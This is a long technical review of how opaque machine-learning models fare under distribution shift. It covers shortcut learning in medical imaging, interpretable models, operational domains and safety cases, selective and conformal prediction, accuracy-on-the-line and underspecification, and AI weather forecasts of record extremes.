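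In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, researchers pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. A trivial model that ranked patients only by the average rate in their hospital system reached an AUROC of 0.861 without using the images. A network they trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two systems, so part of its overall score must have come from telling the hospital systems apart.

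The Blue Bus figure, however, is the same for every crash, while the network did much better than chance within each hospital system. The network therefore had evidence about the patient as well as the hospital. Most models that use shortcuts are probably similar, so it would be too harsh to treat their outputs as mere statistics.

The premise that people should act only on knowledge is the easiest to reject. Doctors often start treating an illness they think is likely without claiming to know that the patient has it, and waiting could be irresponsible. A well-calibrated probability may be enough for such decisions. Vandenburgh's premise is more convincing when people intend to act on the output without further inquiry, as in a court that has only the bus statistics.

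### Which cases are nearby

The safety condition also needs an account of which situations count as nearby. One could define a distance d between situations and require that the belief be true in every situation w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the model gives the same output as in the actual situation w. Vandenburgh explains why calculating d from the pixels fails for images. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, the pixel distance may be very large, though the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the pixel distance is zero, though a lot would have to be different for this to happen.

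He suggests that a situation might count as nearby if it is probable enough, given the model's output. His example is a detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it diagnoses COVID in 90% of patients with either disease. In a hospital with 1,000 COVID patients and one SARS patient, it makes about 900 correct COVID diagnoses and one false one. In a hospital with 1,000 COVID patients and 500 SARS patients, the same detector makes about 450 false ones, so a third of its COVID diagnoses are wrong. Even its correct diagnoses there are unsafe, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS.

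This reading is useful for thinking about distribution shift because it makes safety depend on where people use the model. But a reliabilist who measures success locally would give the same warning, because the share of correct COVID diagnoses has fallen from 99.9% to 67%. The reading also gives up the verdict on the Blue Bus. If the company ran 99.99% of the buses, the chance that the bus belonged to someone else would fall below any reasonable threshold. The belief would count as safe, although the evidence was still purely statistical. Vandenburgh accepts that nobody can yet reduce "nearby" to a technical measure, and that any proposed measure has to be checked against prior judgements about cases.

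### Shortcuts that never fail

Some defenders of opaque models reply that a shortcut does no harm unless it leads to errors. If gulls in a nature reserve always appear against water and warblers always against trees, a classifier that looks only at the background will make no mistakes there. Vandenburgh partly accepts this. He describes a program that must report x, which is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant number y, again 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3. Since y affects the calculation but never the answer, the program is perfectly safe. He also requires a model to withstand only the shifts and adversarial tricks it is likely to meet, not every possible one.

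The reply is right that a shortcut adds no errors while it works. But someone has to know that it will keep working, and a model's record on a reserve where gulls never leave the water cannot show how it will classify a gull on a lawn. Knowing the model's grounds would help people foresee the failure. Durán, the reliabilist, also rejects the criminal-face classifier partly because of its grounds, so the two sides are closer on this point than their theories suggest. However, he treats a link with accepted science as evidence of reliability, not as a further requirement.

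A shortcut that works can also mislead people who combine a model's output with what they already know. DeGrave, quoted by the Allen School, gives the example of a detector that infers COVID-19 from signs that the patient is elderly. He calls this "not wrong per se", since the disease was more common in older patients. But a doctor expects an X-ray finding to be about the lungs. If the doctor has already considered the patient's age, adding the detector's answer counts age twice.

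### Models that people can read

A case from the 1990s shows how much a reader can gain from seeing the grounds of a model's answers. Researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

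The pattern was real, so a model that used it would do well on any test set from the same records. Acting on the model's predictions would have been dangerous, because sending asthmatic patients home would take away the treatment that had kept their risk low. Using the model would itself have caused a concept shift, as described in this report's first section. The researchers could not tell what the neural networks had learned about asthma, or which similar patterns nobody had noticed, and they decided against using the networks on patients.

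Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to pneumonia data. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each f is a curve or a small map that a doctor can inspect. The asthma effect appeared again, along with a similar one for chronic lung disease, and the doctors could remove or redraw a problematic term without retraining the rest. On these data the model was about as accurate as the best opaque models.

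The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. She objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. The explanation cannot match the original in every case, because then nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the opaque model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users may not know which those are.

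Rudin denies that choosing an interpretable model has to mean giving up much accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data have been carefully prepared. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

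Rudin's case is weaker for X-rays and other images, where a single pixel means nothing. She and other researchers have built models that compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples, but it is harder to tell what such a comparison rests on than to read three rules. Simplicity alone does not help either. DeGrave and colleagues tried a simpler model, a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Those inputs were 1,024 features from a neural network, so nobody could interpret the model, and it too did worse on images from elsewhere.

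A model that people can read may also fail when conditions change. The asthma rule was readable, but if nobody had questioned it, it would have been as dangerous as the same pattern inside a neural network. Doctors noticed it because it contradicted something every doctor knows. They might well have accepted a wrong rule that sounded plausible. Nor can anyone learn from reading a model that a hospital will change its treatment policy next year. Readability gives people a chance to catch some faults before they harm anyone, and its value depends on who reads the model.

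Developers can sometimes improve the grounds of a model's answers while the model remains opaque. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that annotating training images in more detail, to direct a network to the diseased areas, can significantly improve its performance on X-rays from other places. Adding more images was less dependable. For four of the nine diseases studied, adding images from another source made performance on the original hospital's data considerably worse.

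### What a success rate leaves out

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept most of what reliabilists say about belief. They compare an opaque model with an expert birdwatcher who identifies a flycatcher at a glance but cannot say exactly how. They object to relying on accuracy alone for decisions that can change the course of someone's life. Courts, banks and hospitals usually give people some way to contest such decisions, and someone has to answer for them, but a high success rate ensures neither.

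COMPAS, a program used to predict rearrest, is another example. A prisoner cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances. It may predict well how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will arrest again, but its prediction cannot show why this prisoner would be one of them. The complaint resembles the one about the Blue Bus, except that here it comes from the person whom a mistake would harm.

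This last point applies to readable models too. Rudin's three rules are also generalisations about groups, and a 19-year-old man cannot dispute his age. A right to contest decisions does not require an interpretable model either. Smart and colleagues propose a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model, through which people can challenge its outputs and hold its designers and users to account. A reliabilist could accept all of this, since none of it depends on understanding the model.

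Such procedures work badly, however, if nobody can see what went into a score. Rudin points out that COMPAS can use more than a hundred pieces of information, and that a typing error in one of them may affect whether someone goes free. This is more a problem of secrecy than of opacity, because disclosing the inputs would let the prisoner find the error. Opacity is a problem when, for example, a judge wants to make allowance for a prisoner's difficult childhood. The judge has to know whether the score already reflects it, and if the model is opaque, the list of inputs may not be enough to tell.

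## The view that a model needs tested limits and the option to decline

A hospital that cannot interpret a model, and doubts that the model's track record will hold everywhere, can still choose where to use it. Safety engineers allow an opaque model to be used under conditions in which it has been tested. They want the surrounding system to detect when those conditions no longer hold and pass the decision to a person, a simpler program or a safe default. Like reliabilists, they count a track record as evidence, but only within stated limits.

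### Operational domains and safety cases

Those limits make up the operational domain. The idea comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adapted it for aircraft. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use the example of a program that finds the runway in camera images during landing. To be within the program's domain, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and rolling no more than 10 degrees to either side. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. Only about 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images in a public training set fell within the limits on position and angle, and the team discarded the rest.

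A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers assemble one. For a car's pedestrian detector, for example, the engineers would start with a hazard, such as the car hitting someone the detector missed. They would then derive a safety requirement for the detector, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, from a requirement for the whole car. They gather training data and separate test data that cover the domain, and testers who did not build the detector check it against the requirement, including near its limits. The two main steps of the argument are that the detector meets its requirement inside the domain and that the car either stays inside the domain or hands over control. Someone has to approve the case before the car goes on the road, and the engineers keep monitoring afterward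 because an assumption that turns out to be false in use can invalidate the whole argument.

This argument doesn't require an explanation of how the detector recognises a person, but it does require the second step to hold. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), the system around the model must ensure that the model receives only inputs from its defined domain. A narrow domain makes the argument easier but the product less useful. A car that can drive itself anywhere has the whole real world as its domain, so it can never hand over control on the grounds that it is outside that domain.

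### Letting a model decline

A model can also decline individual inputs within its domain. In selective prediction, which *SelectiveNet* (2019) traces to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, a model has two parts. A function f gives an answer, and a function g decides whether to release it, with g(x) = 1 for "answer" and 0 for "decline". Usually g compares the model's confidence with a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

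coverage = P(g(X) = 1)

selective risk = P(f(X) ≠ Y, given g(X) = 1)

Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model makes ten predictions, sorted here by confidence. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk for a threshold that accepts that prediction and all those above it.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
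|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. Here it stays at zero until 30% coverage, jumps to 25% at the confident error, falls to 14% after three more right answers, and then rises to 30%, the model's ordinary error rate. Any threshold strict enough to exclude the confident error leaves at most three answers. If all three errors had been at the bottom of the ranking, the curve would have stayed at zero up to 70% coverage.

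*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of setting the threshold. A user who tolerates a risk of at most 20% would maximise coverage within that limit, so the model would answer seven of the ten inputs. A user who needs at least 80% coverage would minimise risk while meeting that requirement, so the model would answer nine, with a risk of 22%. The choice depends on how harmful an error is compared with a declined case.

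Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the risk below a set level with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that when the model answered, its five best guesses would omit the right label at most 2% of the time. With this guarantee, the model answered only about 60% of the test images. The guarantee is based on a labelled sample, so it applies only to photographs from the same source.

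### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. The split version works with any model. For example, an opaque model might predict the strength of concrete in megapascals (MPa), and an engineer might want ranges that contain the true strength 80% of the time.

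1. She sets aside nine samples that the model did not train on and measures their true strength.
2. For each one she computes a calibration score, the absolute difference between prediction and measurement. In order, the scores are 0.5, 1, 1.2, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 9.
3. She multiplies 0.8 by 10, one more than the number of samples, and takes the eighth smallest score, 5 MPa. This is the quantile.
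4. The model predicts 40 MPa for a new sample, so her range is 35 to 45 MPa.

In this literature, and from here on, "coverage" means the probability that the range contains the true value. For a classifier, the score could be one minus the confidence in the correct label, and the prediction set would then contain every label whose score is low enough. A set that contains both "cat" and "dog" doesn't choose between them, much like declining to answer.

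The proof is short. It assumes that the ten samples, nine old and one new, are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally likely. The new sample's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores stand in order. The range contains the true strength if the new score is no more than 5 MPa, which happens when it takes one of the first eight places. The probability is therefore 8/10. In general, with n calibration scores, no ties and a permitted error rate α, the coverage is

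⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The argument never mentions how the model works or whether it is any good. A poor model simply has large scores and wide ranges, which is why the method appeals to people who have to use opaque ones. But the guarantee is an average over inputs. A model's ranges could always be right for common mixes of concrete and nearly always wrong for a rare one.

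Under distribution shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each of the ten places. Suppose the engineer starts using the model on older concrete, where its errors all lie between 6 and 8 MPa. The new score now always comes ninth out of ten, and the range misses every time, although its nominal coverage is still 80%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder case, using 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, ranges with a 90% target covered 90.2% of ordinary test points. When the team resampled the test points to favour certain conditions, coverage fell to 82.2%.

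### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues repair the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration samples of the kinds that are more common in use. The weight of an input x is the density ratio w(x), its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. Each calibration score then counts for

w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where the sum runs over the calibration samples and x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to an infinite score, since nobody knows its true error yet.

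In the concrete example, suppose that three of the nine calibration samples were old, with errors of 4, 5 and 9 MPa, and that two-thirds of the concrete at a new site is old. Each old sample should then count four times as much as a young one. For a new old sample, the weights add up to 6 + 12 + 4 = 22. Scores up to 5 MPa account for 14 of the 22, which is less than the required 80%, and scores up to 9 MPa account for 18, or 82%, so the range widens to 40 ± 9 MPa. If 80% of the concrete is old, the ratio is eight to one, and all nine scores account for only 30 of 38, or 79%. No finite score reaches 80%, so the range becomes infinite, which in effect amounts to declining to answer.

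With the true weights, coverage in the wing-section test returned to 90.8%, although it varied more between splits. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. A common formula, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 6 instead of 9 for the first site and about 4.5 for the second.

The repair assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same, so it covers covariate shift but not concept shift. (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a counterpart for label shift.) The calibration data must include every kind of input that occurs in the new setting. The engineer must also know the density ratio or estimate it well, usually from a large batch of unlabelled new inputs. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) warns that coverage can fall well below the target when the ratio has no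 upper limit or has to be learned, and proposes capping the weights and aiming slightly above the target. Even with correct weights, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) reports that coverage for the one set the engineer has is generally less dependable than it would be without shift.

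### Adjusting as results come in

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about how the data change. Their method makes predictions one after another and corrects itself after each:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate that sets the current range, and errₜ is 1 if the last range missed and 0 if it hit. With the paper's step size of γ = 0.005 and a target of 10%, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens later ranges, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

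Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the actual error rate after T predictions differs from the target by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ). For the settings above, with α₁ also at 10%, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions the error rate could still be 18 percentage points off. Reducing the bound to 1.8 points takes 10,000 predictions, or about forty years at one per trading day. This is a worst case, and the method did much better when Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the volatility of 12 stocks. They plotted four on which a fixed method had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, and report that the adaptive version did well on all 12.

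The method needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A stock price forecast can be checked the next day, but a cancer prognosis may take years to confirm. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is also weaker, because it holds only on average over the stream. Needlessly wide ranges after a crisis can offset a run of misses during it. That may be acceptable to an investor, but it does not protect aircraft passengers when a landing system misses the runway.

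### Tests under shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) ran the most informative recent test of reweighting in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared 12 methods of producing 95% ranges on seven engineering datasets under no shift, a soft shift that kept some overlap with the training data, and a hard shift. The hard shifts included concrete older than any in training, a new kind of fault in jet engines, and the change from autumn to the first winter for a cheap roadside air-quality sensor in Italy.

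Without shift, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under soft shift, a standard conformal method covered 91% of cases overall on six of the datasets, but only 83% in the worst subgroup. Reweighting raised these figures to 95% and 92%. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite range covered between 40% and 75% on average. Some failures occurred because models built from decision trees return a constant beyond the edge of their training data. After training on buildings with at most 25% glazing, two of these models predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, where the observed average was 25.4. Conformal ranges around such predictions covered only 3% or 4% of cases, because their width had been calibrated for buildings with less glazing.

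Reweighting did better mainly by declining. It gave no finite range for 85% of the hard-shift cases, and for 98% on the five datasets where the new inputs lay beyond the training range. Declining is the right response when the calibration data contain nothing comparable. On old concrete, it answered 3% of cases and its ranges covered only 67% of those, though this amounts to about eight samples per run. The method declined because the effective sample was small, and better estimates of the density ratio would not have made it decline less. Under soft shift, where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio for six datasets, it declined 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

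An engineer who uses the method therefore has to plan for the cases the model declines, perhaps with a wider safety margin, a new measurement or a human reviewer. If the model declines most cases, it saves little work.

Exchangeability can also fail when nothing in the environment has changed. The jet-engine data contain many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration readings at random, so that the same engines appeared in training and calibration, the coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines fell from 96% to 90%. The model made smaller errors on engines it was trained on, so the ranges were too narrow. Calibrating on whole engines avoided this problem.

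Seven datasets is a small sample. Three of them come from simulators, and only the air-quality data follow a device in the field over time. Lawal and colleagues did not test online adjustment, though they suggest the air-quality sensor as a natural trial for it, so the only evidence here for the method comes from its inventors.

### What European law asks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require an interpretable model, so it is closer to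 the engineers' position than to Rudin's.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists credit scoring and recruitment among the standalone systems and medical devices among the regulated products. It adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

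### Limits that nobody named

People define an operational domain in terms they can name, such as rain, roll angle or scanner type, but a model may fail because of conditions nobody thought of. A sensible domain for the COVID-19 detectors of 2020 might have been "frontal chest X-rays of adults", which would have included many images from Valencia. Hardly anyone would have added a condition about the style of the letters that mark left and right. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) observes that a domain described by weather and road features is different in kind from the distribution of pixels that reaches the model.

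Even a condition that engineers have named may be hard to enforce. The runway detector's domain excludes fog, but the dataset has no weather records, so the domain monitor that Dario and colleagues built checks only the aircraft's position and angles. They then added fog, blur, glare and noise to 2,212 test images. The positions and angles stayed the same, so that monitor could not detect the changes. They therefore use two more monitors, one that compares properties such as brightness with those of the training images and one that looks for unusual values inside the network. To the extent that such detectors of unfamiliar inputs work, they can also help with conditions that engineers have not named.

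Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, state the objection as a theorem. They construct two models that differ only in how they respond to one feature, which is zero throughout the test data. The models give identical outputs on that data, so their accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage are also identical. Once the feature appears in use, one model's accuracy drops. The three acknowledge that they prove only that such pairs exist, not that they are common. The theorem is also a weaker objection to the engineers' position than to relying on test scores alone. Inputs with the new feature lie outside anything tested, so a careful system should decline them, although it can do so only if somebody records the feature.

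One response is to derive the domain from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) uses a fixed procedure to draw a region around recorded operating conditions, and leaves out neural detectors because each would need its own safety argument. This reduces reliance on human categories such as "night", but the region still depends on which variables someone chose to record.

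Even the most detailed description of the inputs cannot reveal a concept shift. In the air-quality data, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single measurement, but winter and the ageing of the sensor had changed what the readings meant. A Gaussian process, a common statistical method, missed the true carbon monoxide level in more than a quarter of the hours each month from December to March, against a target of 5%. Its operators could have discovered this within days by keeping the reference instrument running beside the sensor. Such checks are a modest burden on a city road but a much larger one where each true answer requires a biopsy.

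## Whether accuracy measured in testing carries over to new conditions

Narrow operational domains would matter less if a model's accuracy on its own test set predicted its accuracy elsewhere well. Statistical theory does not guarantee this, so researchers train many models and compare each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on data from another source. Early experiments suggested that high accuracy carries over fairly well, but later ones revealed failures that the averages had hidden.

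### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models in this way, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. Some of the new test sets were attempts to recreate an old one by the same procedure. Others contained satellite images from later years, or wildlife camera photographs from places not in the training data.

When the team plotted accuracy under new conditions against accuracy in the original test, the points often fell close to a straight line, especially after a probit transform of both axes. The transform, written Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that much probability below it. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near 100%. R² in the table is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 means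 a perfect fit.

| Training source | New test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A rebuilt version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after earlier training on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

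Accuracy can fall under new conditions even when R² is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probit of the new accuracy is 0.7 times the probit of the old. Models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on the old test then keep their order but score about 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% on the new one. Switching from the 95% model to the 99% model removes 80% of the errors on the old test but only about 59% on the new one.

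Fitting the line also requires labelled data from the new setting, and anyone who has such data can measure their own model's accuracy on it. Without labels, the finding is mainly useful for ranking models. The model that did better on the old test will probably do better on the new one, but nobody can predict how well from the old test alone.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Take two classes whose inputs form round clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. In the new setting, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. For a linear classifier that does not depend on Δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

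|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to whichever direction the classifier uses, so the random part of the shift hardly affects the classifier, and the right-hand side shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows. The rest of the shift weakens the signal or increases the noise in the same proportion for every classifier, which produces a line with slope α/γ.

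The theory depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models have learned, which is a poor assumption when they have learned shortcuts. For example, if many detectors rely on the marker in the corner of an X-ray and the next hospital uses a different marker, the shift changes the feature they rely on.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to this pattern, the most worrying of them in medicine. On Camelyon17, a dataset of breast-cancer tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at a new one. The hospitals differed largely in how they stained and imaged the tissue. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also broke the pattern, with an R² of 0.44. The fit improved to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, as the theory predicts.

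### Models with equal test scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already described a reason for such scatter in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models with equally good test results. Two of those models may differ only in the random seed used in training, which sets things like a network's starting values. Because their test results are equally good, the developer ends up with one or the other by chance.

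Researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly predict its accuracy on altered ones. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate on both ordinary and altered images. Across 30 versions of it, however, the standard deviation was still 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

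These results are compatible with the straight-line relationship that Miller and colleagues found. Their models ranged from poor to excellent, and across such a wide range test accuracy predicts much of the difference in accuracy under new conditions. The 50 networks had almost the same test accuracy, so it could hardly predict how they would differ. Test accuracy can therefore help a hospital choose between an 80% model and a 95% one, but not between several models that are all claimed to be 95% accurate.

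D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in models built for clinics. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. AUROC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four cameras used in training but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker, because although accuracy on one skin type varied more between versions than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), the team calls that analysis exploratory.

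Underspecification differs from the case where the data themselves reward a shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and the marks can hold information that the picture of the mole lacks. Any model that does as well as possible on such data will use the marks, so retraining will reproduce the fault. With underspecification, several solutions fit the data equally well, so one training run may produce a model that relies on a shortcut and the next may not. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models' test scores lay between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

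A stress test is therefore evidence about the particular model tested. If the developer retrains the model on the same data and gets the same test score, the hospital should still repeat the stress test.

### What benchmarks and averages hide

The straight-line relationship between test accuracy and accuracy in new conditions is puzzling for critics who worry about shortcuts. If a model can gain test accuracy by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere, higher test accuracy should sometimes go with lower accuracy in new conditions, but on most benchmarks it does not.

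Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that shortcuts still work in most benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Photographs of cows from another country are a distribution shift, but the classifier will still do well if those cows also stand on grass. Salaudeen and colleagues worked out the conditions a shift must meet to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and showed that under those conditions the correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed that correlation. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which features occur together.

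Someone who trusts track records could reply that many real shifts also leave shortcuts intact. The satellite and wildlife benchmarks come from real changes of time and place, and the linear relationship held on both, though less well for wildlife. The audit weakens the evidence that shortcuts rarely break, but it does not show that they break often. Researchers would need a representative sample of the shifts that models encounter in use to find out how often shortcuts break, and existing benchmarks do not provide one.

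Even where a benchmark contains broken shortcuts, averaging can hide them. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 new cases are ones where a shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| | Old test | 800 ordinary new cases | 200 with a broken shortcut | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 70% | 82.0% |
| Model B | 95% | 92% | 50% | 83.6% |

Model B does better on both the old test and the new cases as a whole, so the two models fit the usual pattern. However, Model B is a much worse choice for one case in five.

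*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches new test sets for groups on which models that scored higher on the old test tend to be less accurate. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the new data. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the team, said in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the model with the best average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data.

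Anyone who searches a large set of examples for reversals will find some by chance, so the finding matters most if the subsets correspond to recognisable kinds of cases, as the team reports they do. A hospital still has to know which of its patients belong to such a group before it can act on the result.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the overall correlation between old and new accuracy negative, even without a hidden subgroup. One stress test also cannot substitute for another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares benchmarks that score training methods by their accuracy on the group where it is lowest. Results on two popular benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly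 on the other.

### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting allows a stricter test than collections of photographs because outcomes are known within days and AI models can be compared with strong physical models. Physical models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and these equations are not limited to conditions in the historical record. AI weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather instead learn from a few decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. On standard average scores, they match or beat the leading physical system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

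In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that this success did not extend to record-breaking weather. They took local records for heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and compared three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, on later events that broke those records (described in *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang's team concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty in extrapolating.

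Van Velthoven and colleagues object that the comparison would have made even an ideal AI forecast look bad. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39 °C, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to give that average. If researchers evaluate only the days that reached 42 °C, the forecast is three degrees too low every time, and the gap would be wider if they chose even hotter days. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it can predict 42 °C. It can also predict 42 °C on a day that only reaches 36 °C, but an evaluation restricted to record days leaves out that error.

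The fairer test uses ensembles, which produce dozens of possible futures and so give a probability for each outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical one on land in 2022, using local monthly records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score for heat is

∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz, for z from u upwards

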